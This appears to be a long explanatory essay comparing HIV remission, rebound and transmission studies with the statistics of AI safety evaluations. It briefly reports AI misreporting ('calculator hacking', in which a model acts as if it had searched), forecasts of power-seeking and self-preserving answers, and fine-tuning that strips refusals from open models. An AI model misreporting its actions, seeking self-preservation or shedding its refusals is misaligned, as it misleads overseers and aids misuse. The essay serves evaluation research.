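Two men in Boston with HIV came closer to that number than most. Both had cancers of the blood or lymph system and received stem cell transplants, which replace a patient's immune system with a donor's. They stayed on ART throughout to protect the new cells. Henrich, Hanhauser and colleagues (2014) report in *Antiretroviral-Free HIV-1 Remission and Viral Rebound Following Allogeneic Stem Cell Transplantation* that years after the transplants, at most one in 100,000 of the men's blood cells was still their own.

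The researchers collected white cells with a machine that filtered 1.5 to 2.5 times each man's total blood volume. They looked for HIV DNA in 26 million cells from patient A and 24 million from patient B, and found none. They cultured 150 million CD4 cells from patient A and 160 million from patient B, and no virus grew. Patient B also agreed to rectal biopsies, because the gut holds many CD4 cells. The biopsies yielded 1.2 million cells, about 300,000 of them CD4 cells, and the researchers found no HIV DNA in them.

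The team had checked that their primers matched each man's virus and had run the cultures alongside cells from a patient known to carry HIV, so poorly fitting primers and broken reagents are unlikely to explain the negative results. But the sample was small. It contained 150 million cells, about one in 6,700 of the body's CD4 cells, assuming a total of one trillion. By the rule of three, a negative culture of that size is compatible with up to 20,000 infected cells in the body.

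The published limits make the cultures look more reassuring than they are. Henrich and colleagues report patient A's DNA result as below 0.12 copies per million cells, which is the 95% limit (3 copies per 26 million cells). They report the culture as below 0.007 infectious cells per million, which is 1 per 150 million. A reservoir at exactly that level would produce a negative culture 37% of the time. The 95% limit for the culture is 0.02 infectious cells per million (3 per 150 million).

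Both men then stopped ART under supervision. Patient A had eight negative viral load tests before a test detected the virus on day 84, at 904 copies/ml. Four days later he had 127,843 copies/ml. Patient B had 21 negative tests, and on two of those days a single-copy assay with a limit of 0.4 copies/ml was also negative. He developed a fever on day 219. On day 225, two weeks after his last negative test, he had 1.9 million copies/ml.

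That is a doubling time of at most about 20 hours. The donors had never had HIV, so the men's new immune systems had no existing defenses against it. Genetic analysis indicated that each man's rebound had started from one or very few cells.

The mistaken hope of a remission harmed both men. They became ill, and patient A's virus became resistant to one of his drugs. Hill and colleagues estimate that the virus could have refilled the reservoir to its usual size before the men resumed treatment, which would have undone the benefit of the transplant.

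### The Mississippi child

A baby born in Mississippi to a woman with untreated HIV started ART 30 hours after birth. The baby's viral load was 19,812 copies/ml at 31 hours and below 48 by day 29. The mother stopped giving the drugs when the child was about 18 months old, by her account, and the child missed several clinic visits. When they returned at 23 months, doctors expected a high viral load but detected no virus.

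Persaud, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Absence of detectable HIV-1 viremia after treatment cessation in an infant*, cultured 22 million of the child's resting CD4 cells, and no virus grew. The mother's cells served as a rough positive control, since 137 per million of them yielded virus in the same kind of culture. At that frequency, the child's sample would have contained about 3,000 virus-yielding cells.

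Some tests were positive. At 24 months, 4 ml of plasma gave a signal equivalent to 1 copy/ml, and one of three wells of another cell type contained HIV DNA. At 26 months the plasma was negative, but one of six wells of mixed white cells was positive. These DNA tests used 14,000 to 154,000 cells each, far fewer than in Boston, because doctors can take only a little blood from a toddler. Persaud and colleagues concluded that a reservoir that could restart the infection might never have formed, or might have shrunk drastically.

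At a routine visit 27.6 months after treatment stopped, the child's virus had returned, at 16,750 copies/ml. Luzuriaga, Gay and colleagues (2015) report in *Viremic relapse after HIV-1 remission in a perinatally infected child* that laboratories had by then cultured 64 million of the child's cells without growing any virus. The returning virus was 98.6% identical to the mother's and so uniform that it had probably not been multiplying during the remission. The faint DNA signals had kept recurring, but attempts to sequence that DNA failed, so nobody knows whether it belonged to the virus that came back.

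Ananworanich and Robb (2014), in *The transient HIV remission in the Mississippi baby*, write that the case had raised hopes of a cure without a transplant, and call the relapse an "unwelcome surprise". Something similar happened to two other infants, in Canada and Milan. Kalidasan and Theva Das (2020), in *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, write that both started ART within a day of birth and showed no working virus for almost three years, until treatment stopped and their viral loads rose sharply.

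### Day 288

Cummins and colleagues followed a 55-year-old man at the Mayo Clinic who had received a transplant for leukemia. He stopped ART 784 days after the transplant. His plasma tested negative until day 288 of the interruption, when it had 60 copies/ml. Five days later it had 1,640 copies/ml, and he restarted treatment.

The paper's summary lists a large culture and a colon biopsy among the negative results at the time he stopped treatment, but the dates in the body of the paper are less reassuring. The biopsy, which found no infected cells in 105 thin sections, was taken 651 days before he stopped. The culture of more than 400 million cells, the largest in any of these cases, came 104 days after he stopped. Before then, the largest culture after the transplant had used 85 million cells, and a DNA test on day 436 had still been barely positive for one of two viral genes.

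The large culture shows that even a test of 400 million cells can miss the virus. The man was carrying the virus that would return six months later, but none of it grew. Sequencing of about 705,000 blood cells taken the same day also found no viral DNA. After the rebound, a search of 3.7 million cells found a single intact copy. If infected cells had been equally common on the earlier date, a sample of 705,000 would have missed them 83% of the time.

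The returning virus was also genetically distant from every sequence the researchers had found in his blood before the transplant. His partner's virus was unrelated, so a new infection from the partner is very unlikely. Cummins and colleagues suspect that the virus came from cells elsewhere in the body. If so, the blood samples were too small and also came from the wrong place, and taking more blood would not have solved the second problem.

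| Patient | CD4 cells cultured, no virus grown | 95% upper limit, infectious cells per million | Virus first detected after stopping ART | First reading, copies/ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston A | 150 million | 0.020 | 84 days | 904 |
| Boston B | 160 million | 0.019 | 225 days | 1,900,000 |
| Mississippi child | 64 million in total | 0.047 | 27.6 months | 16,750 |
| Mayo Clinic | over 400 million, during the interruption | 0.007 | 288 days | 60 |

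The child had the smallest negative sample and by far the longest remission. Four patients are too few to prove much, but these results don't support the idea that a larger negative culture predicts a longer remission.

### What the time to rebound reveals

Hill and colleagues use the time before rebound to estimate how much virus remained. In their model, as in Conway and Coombs's model of blips, each dormant cell can die, divide or become active at random. A cell that becomes active may start a chain of new infections or die without starting one.

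A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let L be the number of dormant cells with working virus when treatment stops, a the rate at which each of them restarts the infection, and δ the rate at which the reservoir shrinks. The chance that nothing has restarted by time t is then

P(no restart by t) = exp(−a·L·(1 − e^(−δt))/δ)

This is the blood formula with expected restarts in place of expected detections. A long wait before rebound is evidence of a small reservoir, because having fewer dormant cells makes a long wait more likely. As t grows, the probability levels off at exp(−a·L/δ), the chance that every dormant cell dies without restarting the infection, which would be a cure.

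With a half-life of 44 months, only 31% of the expected restarts occur in the first two years, and 85% in the first ten. Most of the risk therefore remains after two years without detectable virus, which makes the Mississippi child's relapse after 27 months less surprising than it seemed.

In the full model, shrinking the reservoir a hundredfold to a thousandfold delays rebound by a few months. Curing most patients takes a reduction of more than ten-thousandfold, to fewer than 100 cells. A culture like those in Boston cannot distinguish the two situations. It would be negative more than 98% of the time with 100 cells left in the body, but still half of the time with 4,600.

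Hill and colleagues estimated from the Boston patients' negative cultures that about 4,600 dormant cells remained in patient A and 4,300 in patient B, with a 95% range from roughly 300 to 20,000. These estimates implied that each man had about a 2% chance of being cured. In June 2013, when the doctors first spoke publicly about the cases, the men had gone eight and 15 weeks without detectable virus, and many people believed they were in long-term remission. Given those weeks, the model would have raised their chances of a cure to only 3% and 6%. After the rebounds, the estimates became 4,500 cells for patient A and 1,800 for patient B.

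Hill and colleagues conclude that the rebounds were not very surprising, but they reached this conclusion after the fact. The 2% also depends on a prior under which very large reductions are unlikely without strong evidence. Someone who expected more from transplants would have chosen a prior that favored larger reductions. The model also assumes that dormant cells wake at the same rate in everyone. If the rates vary between patients, six months without virus implies a reduction of about 430-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

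In a Belgian trial, *Rapid viral rebound after analytical treatment interruption*, Pannus, Rutsaert and colleagues (2020) screened 114 people and stopped treatment in 16 who had unusually small reservoirs, with very little HIV DNA and RNA in their blood cells. The virus returned in all 16 within two to eight weeks. The amount of residual virus in their plasma did not predict how soon the virus returned, and five of them had none that an ultrasensitive test could detect.

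Zero remissions in 16 patients is still consistent with a true remission rate of up to 17%. But the model would have predicted quick rebounds in these patients, because their median of 0.042 infectious cells per million was only about 24 times lower than the level in Hill and colleagues' typical patient. In the model, rebound is delayed by months only if the reduction is at least a hundredfold.

Recent trials have done only a little better. Goujard, Romero-Martin and colleagues (*RHIVIERA-01*, 2026) stopped treatment in 16 people who had started ART soon after infection and had a genetic profile common among people who control the virus without drugs. Half had more than 50 copies/ml within 23 days, but one has stayed below 50 for over 30 months. Scheck, Miller and colleagues (*IL-15 Superagonist N-803*, 2026) gave 19 people an immune stimulant and antibodies before stopping their ART, and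 two remained off it for 24 weeks.

### People whose virus has not returned

The first person cured of HIV, known as the Berlin patient, had two transplants to treat his leukemia, from a donor with a rare mutation. People who inherit this mutation from both parents lack CCR5 on their cells, a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. By 2017 the patient had been off ART for more than ten years without a rebound.

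The Berlin patient's donor cells gave a reason to expect that result. The Boston patients had no such reason, because their donors had normal CCR5 and a single reactivated infected cell could infect the new immune system. In the Berlin patient, virus from a leftover cell would have found few cells to enter. The protection is incomplete because some strains enter cells through a different protein. Cummins and colleagues mention a patient who had a similar donor and whose virus switched to that route and returned.

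Normal CCR5 does not make a rebound certain either. *Absence of viral rebound for 18 months without antiretrovirals* (Sáez‐Cirión, Mamez and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient in Geneva whose donor had normal CCR5. By the simplified formula, only a quarter of the expected restarts would happen within 18 months. Thomas Kahlert, the "second Berlin patient", received a transplant in October 2015 from a donor with one copy of the mutation, which leaves cells open to infection. *I Just Felt It* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that doctors have detected no HIV in him since and that he is considered cured.

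The doctors' own reports tend to be more cautious. Dickter, Weibel and colleagues (2022), in *The “City of Hope” Patient*, describe "prolonged HIV-1 remission" in a man diagnosed in 1988. Zaegel‐Faucher, Boschi and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of viral rebound without antiretrovirals*, call a woman treated in Marseille "a new case of a potential cure of HIV?", with the question mark in the title. Ellerton counts 13 people cured worldwide, but according to Vázquez (2026), in *AIDS 2026*, the two most recent, in Essen and Kansas City, *could* become the 12th and 13th.

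Part of the caution concerns what "cure" means. Kalidasan and Theva Das distinguish a sterilizing cure, which eliminates every infected cell, from a functional cure, which controls the virus long-term without drugs. Doctors can only infer a sterilizing cure, because no one can examine every cell, but they can observe a functional cure, and the evidence for it grows with each year off treatment.

Cell tests can also mislead in the opposite direction from the Boston cases, where the virus returned after negative results. *Autopsy Study Defines Composition and Dynamics of the HIV-1 Reservoir* notes that researchers found traces of HIV DNA in some samples from transplant patients whose virus never returned, including the Berlin patient. The traces could be defective fragments or laboratory errors.

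Remission without a transplant is possible too. *A child with perinatal HIV infection and long-term sustained virological control* (2019) describes a South African child who had a short course of ART in infancy and still tested negative for HIV at nine and a half. The Mississippi child's history would have looked much the same before the relapse.

### Couples in which one partner has HIV

Sexual transmission requires virus in the body fluids that reach the partner, so a dormant cell that releases no virus matters far less for transmission than for a cure. The question is whether the virus that circulates under treatment, including residual viremia and blips, is ever enough to infect a partner.

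Early evidence came from people who were not on treatment. Quinn, Wawer and colleagues (2000), in *Viral Load and Heterosexual Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, followed 415 couples in Uganda in which one partner had HIV. The other partner became infected in 90 couples, a rate of 11.8 per 100 person-years, and the risk rose steeply with the first partner's viral load. No infections occurred in the 51 couples in which the partner with HIV had fewer than 1,500 copies/ml. With so few couples, however, the result was compatible with infections in up to 5.7% of such couples over the same period.

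HPTN 052 was a randomized trial of 1,763 couples, nearly all heterosexual, in nine countries. The partners with HIV started ART either at once or only after their immune systems had weakened. *Antiretroviral Therapy for the Prevention of HIV-1 Transmission* (Cohen, Chen et al., 2016) reports the final results. During the trial, 78 of the initially uninfected partners acquired HIV. The researchers compared the genes of the viruses in each couple to find out whether the infection came from the study partner. They could do this for 72 infections, of which 46 were *linked*, meaning that the virus matched the study partner's.

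Three of the linked infections were in the group that started treatment immediately and 43 in the group that waited, a 93% reduction in risk. None occurred while treatment kept the virus stably suppressed, defined in the trial as 400 copies/ml or less. Eight occurred after the partner with HIV had started ART, either before the drugs had suppressed the virus or after they had stopped working.

Most couples in HPTN 052 reported using condoms, so the trial could not show whether treatment alone was enough to prevent transmission. Three later studies counted only periods in which a couple had sex without condoms, the uninfected partner took no preventive drugs, and the other partner's viral load was below 200 copies/ml. PARTNER followed heterosexual and gay couples in Europe (Rodger, Cambiano and colleagues, 2016). Opposites Attract followed gay couples in Australia, Brazil and Thailand (Bavinton,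 Pinto and colleagues, 2018). PARTNER2 continued the European study with gay couples only, and its total includes the gay couples' earlier years in PARTNER (Rodger, Cambiano and colleagues, 2019).

| Study | Couples | Couple-years that counted | Sex acts without a condom | New infections | Linked | Upper limit per 100 couple-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | 888 | 1,238 | about 58,000 | 11 | 0 | 0.30 |
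| Opposites Attract | 343 | 232 | about 12,400 | 3 | 0 | 1.59 |
| PARTNER2 | 782 | 1,593 | about 76,000 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 |

The upper limits are slightly higher than the rule of three would give, because the researchers divided 3.69 rather than 3 by the couple-years. The 3.69 comes from the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error above it instead of 5%.

### Why this zero is convincing

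Zero linked infections could mean that treatment prevents transmission, that the couples had little exposure, or that the researchers missed infections. The studies provide good evidence against the last two.

Patel, Borkowf and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating per-act HIV transmission risk*, put the risk of anal sex with an untreated partner at 138 per 10,000 acts for the receptive partner and 11 per 10,000 for the insertive one. At these rates, about 80 of the uninfected men in PARTNER2 should have acquired HIV from their partners, even if they had always been the insertive partner. With 80 infections expected, the chance of seeing none is too small for luck to be a serious explanation.

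The 15 unlinked infections served as a positive control. More than a third of the uninfected men in PARTNER2 also had sex without condoms outside the relationship, and some acquired HIV from those other partners. The study's regular HIV tests detected those infections, so they would very probably have detected infections from the study partners too. The AI evaluations discussed so far rarely have a control of this kind, in which the target is present during the real test and the procedure detects it.

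The couples studies also tested the viral load result as clinics use it. A couple's follow-up time counted if the latest reading was below 200 copies/ml and no more than a year old. Many of the participants must have had residual viremia throughout, and some will have had blips between visits. The finding of zero transmissions already includes whatever risk those carried, without a separate estimate of how much virus the test missed.

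The result is still an upper limit. A rate of 0.23 per 100 couple-years would mean one infection a year among about 430 couples, or a risk of about 2.3% per couple over ten years. After PARTNER, when the limit for anal sex was higher, Rodger and colleagues asked for longer follow-up before anyone drew firm conclusions about gay couples. After PARTNER2, they called the risk "effectively zero". That judgment goes somewhat beyond the statistics, but it is supported by other evidence that transmission becomes rarer as viral load falls, and researchers have found no linked infection from a stably suppressed partner in any of the studies.

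This is the basis of the slogan "undetectable equals untransmittable", or U=U. The slogan applies only to sex, because the couples studies did not measure transmission through breast milk or shared needles. It also applies only while treatment continues, as the infections after treatment failure in HPTN 052 show.

### Where the lines at 200 and 1,000 come from

The word "undetectable" in the slogan is misleading, because the studies did not require an undetectable viral load. All three used a cutoff of 200 copies/ml, ten times the lowest level the cobas test can quantify. The patient with 35 copies/ml is safely below that cutoff, and a more sensitive test would change what the laboratory calls the result without changing the risk of transmission.

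A line at 200 also has a practical advantage over one at 50, since measurement scatter seldom pushes a well-suppressed patient above it.

WHO uses a higher threshold, 1,000 copies/ml. It lowered its definition of treatment failure to that level from 5,000 in 2013 because it judged that disease progression and transmission were both rare below 1,000. Under WHO's 2023 policy brief, patients above 1,000 are unsuppressed. Patients with detectable virus at or below 1,000 are suppressed and have an "almost zero or negligible" risk of infecting a sexual partner, while patients with no virus detected have zero risk.

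The evidence for the middle group comes from *The risk of sexual transmission of HIV in individuals with low-level HIV viraemia* (Broyles, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a review of eight studies with 7,762 couples in 25 countries. Only two of the recorded transmissions came from a partner whose latest result was below 1,000 copies/ml, and those results were 50 and 53 days old. Boston patient B went from undetectable to 1.9 million copies/ml in 14 days without drugs, so a result from seven weeks earlier is weak evidence of the viral load on the day of infection.

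WHO's boundary between "suppressed" and "undetectable" depends on the test used, and it has weaker support than the lines at 200 and 1,000 copies/ml, which are based mainly on observed outcomes. The couples studies found no linked infections from anyone below 200, whether or not the test had detected virus. A patient with 35 copies/ml is therefore in a group with no observed transmissions, but WHO describes that patient's risk as slightly above zero.

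Convenience played a part in the choice of 1,000 copies per millilitre as the threshold. Many clinics in poorer countries send dried blood on cards for testing, and tests on these samples cannot reliably detect much lower levels. But the threshold is useful only because people below it rarely transmit the virus. If they often did, clinics would need a more sensitive test.

A viral load threshold that predicts one outcome does not always predict another. Patients who stay between 200 and 1,000 copies/ml are very unlikely to infect anyone, but their own viral load is more likely to rise than that of fully suppressed patients. No plasma result has been low enough to establish a cure. Boston patient B tested below 0.4 copies/ml, 500 times lower than the couples' cutoff, three months before his virus returned. The couples' cutoff was cruder, but it could be trusted for transmission because researchers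 had followed people who tested below it and counted the infections.

A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities would need the same kind of support. If a developer releases models that solve fewer than ten of 20 hacking tasks, it will know little about how much harm that threshold allows until someone has followed such models in use and counted the attacks they helped with. That would be harder than following couples, because many victims of a cyberattack never learn whether an AI model was involved, while the uninfected partners in PARTNER2 took regular HIV tests.

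## Experiments on AI models: rare behavior, effort and scoring errors

An evaluation can miss a behavior because the behavior is too rare to appear in the test, the model had too little time or too few tools, or the grader marked a success as a failure. Researchers have run experiments on all three problems.

### A clean test and a million uses

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000, and an evaluator tries 2,100 prompts with one answer each. The evaluator has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If so, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 700 for the rate. That limit is correct, but the model will still give about ten harmful answers in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

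Two very different models can share this average rate. In one, every request has the same tiny chance of producing a harmful answer. In the other, one request in 1,000 produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the rest never do. The second model is easier to misuse, because anyone who finds a risky request can repeat it and expect a harmful answer within about 100 tries. An evaluator who samples one answer per prompt cannot tell the two models apart.

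### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's rare behaviors over many queries from a test too small to show them even once. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behavior. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful one.

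Measuring a tiny probability by sampling would take thousands of answers per query, so the researchers mostly used a shortcut. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. They chose one sentence that would count as harmful, fed it to the model after each query, and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. This gives the chance that the model would write that exact sentence, in only one pass through the model. Viral load tests have no such shortcut, because they detect virus only by finding copies of it.

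Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To predict how high those probabilities will go in a larger set, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

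ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the forecast's assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase.

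| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A test that samples one answer to each of those 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing. Even so, the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that works about once in every 60 attempts.

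### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used a small part of these queries as the test and a much larger part as a stand-in for real use.

In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the main experiments, which used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the worst 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of these large errors concern extremely small probabilities, however, and the average gap between the forecast and actual probabilities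 was below 0.02.

Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error because, like a false negative, it makes a model look safer than it is. The method did this 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did it 72% of the time.

They also forecast how common high-risk queries would be when those queries were too rare to expect even one in the test. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the bell curve. This is probably the most useful finding for evaluators, because they face the same situation after a null result.

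In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, but a choice between two written options may not predict what a model does in an open-ended task.

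The method has three limits. A forecast based on ten queries can change a lot if the test includes one unusual query. The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, but real attackers adapt to the model. Finally, the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Popular products receive billions of queries a day, and checking the forecasts at that scale would have been too expensive.

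### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

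| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when tested with one answer per request but were ten percentage points apart with more answers, so a single-answer test can also rank models wrongly.

Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. Replicate blood tests have the same problem. The Olmo result of 17.9% suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, because an error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a higher figure. But the judge could make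 more mistakes on other models' answers.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the next. Applying extreme value theory to estimates for many requests still helped to predict the risk on new ones.

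*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach and measures the probability of individual rare outputs, which could serve as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further by training agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst failures on a larger set.

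Outside evaluators often cannot see or alter a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior from the model's answers alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe answers, generates variations on them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share of the last set that reaches the target severity. If three rounds each keep the top 10% and a fifth of the last set reaches the target, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

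Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power, with as few as 200 answers per model. Answers vary in length, so each round can get closer to the target. This would be difficult for a behavior that is either fully present or absent. They also generate their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and they caution that the resulting probabilities are not rates in real use.

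### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used real prompts instead. The OpenAI researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write a replacement. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies. After the new model's release, the same graders counted the same misbehavior in its real conversations. This follow-up is the closest equivalent to following HIV patients after a test, although the researchers counted bad replies and not any harm they caused.

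They also compared the results with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had drawn misbehavior from earlier models. A model could pass this test every time and still misbehave in real use. For extremist content, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both failed 0.0% of the time on the test, but the rate in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The lower figure probably rests on only one or two cases, so the size of the rise is uncertain. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the test fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, while the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

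Replaying conversations gave better forecasts for those two categories, at 1.3 and 12.0 per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models studied. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had, and it was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where rates changed by at least half, which is when a forecast is most useful.

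The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More conversations would not have corrected these errors, just as testing more plasma does not help when an assay's primers do not match the virus.

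The researchers also stated a detection limit, which HIV laboratories do routinely and AI evaluators rarely do. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 of its conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. Their limit was 0.00286%, or one conversation in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000. Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search would reliably detect a new behavior only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for ten new behaviors at once. At a rate of one in 35,000, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%.

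OpenAI acknowledges that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

### More attempts and larger budgets

The number of attempts also matters in tests of skill. UK AISI tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, and five attempts all fail 17% of the time. An evaluator who ran only a few attempts could easily have reported that the model couldn't solve it.

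Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use in each attempt. Until late 2025, raising this limit rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models tended to get stuck early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models benefited from token limits 10 to 50 times higher than evaluators typically set. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled.

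AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives later results from several fields. The time horizon in the table is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

| Test | Token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | above 10 million, up to 50 million | about 8% of tasks solved only in this range |
| Cyber time horizon of leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million | from about 2 hours to about 14 |
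| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | performance up about 25% |
| Expert-level academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | performance up about 22% |
| Medical conversations | beyond the usual budget | no further gain |

A token limit affects long, hard tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. One of the cyber ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators often care most about tasks of that length.

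Many attackers could also afford such budgets. In the study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and at most $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators must run many tasks several times each.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the testing conditions more systematically. They gave six models five sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 999 submissions per attempt. After each submission, the model was told either whether its answer was correct or, in the other condition, only that the answer had been saved. Being able to submit repeatedly helped on all five sets. Feedback helped most on a set of software problems and on the academic questions.

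Whether a test should include feedback depends on the danger it tests for. An intruder in a computer network usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not learn of a mistake until much later, or may not know what went wrong. Feedback also makes guessing easier. The researchers reduced this problem by removing multiple-choice questions, but a correct answer on the 50th submission is still weaker evidence of knowledge than one on the first.

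A score that stops rising as the budget grows suggests, but does not prove, that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits or poor handling of long records of earlier work can also stop the rise. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking when a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Where the comparison with blood fails

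Running ten independent attempts at a task is much like testing ten portions of the same plasma. The chance of success on each attempt stays the same, but with more attempts the evaluator is less likely to miss that the model can succeed.

A larger budget per attempt, unlike a larger plasma sample, can change the quantity being measured. Testing 20 milliliters of plasma instead of one gives a better estimate of the same viral load. But a model with 50 million tokens can finish tasks that it cannot finish with 2.5 million. Both results can be accurate, because they describe what the model can do with different resources.

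A more thorough evaluation therefore does not necessarily get closer to a single true level of capability. Evaluators have to decide whose resources to match, such as a lone criminal's or a government's, and test with at least that much. The amount of testing needed grows as tokens get cheaper, because a lone criminal can then afford what only a well-funded group could before.

Developers can also change the model itself, so a negative result for one version may not apply to the next. The version of Mythos Preview that completed the previously unsolved range was newer than the one UK AISI had first tested, although both had the same name.

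### Tools and fine-tuning

Better tools can matter as much as a bigger budget. In one case, they raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on software flaws from 5% to 71%. Small shortcomings in a test can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that nine shortcomings that each cut a model's performance by 10% would together leave 39% of it. That assumes the losses are independent, and in practice a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

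Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove a model's refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models from two families on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They compared each model's "effective dangerous capability" before and after. This is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, multiplied by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

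Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90% and leaves its knowledge unchanged, the score becomes 0.63. In the actual experiments, the increase was larger for bigger models, probably because they knew more to begin with.

The score is only a rough measure. Each question has four options, so a model that complied with everything but guessed every answer would score 0.25. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions also do not show that a model could guide someone through a dangerous project.

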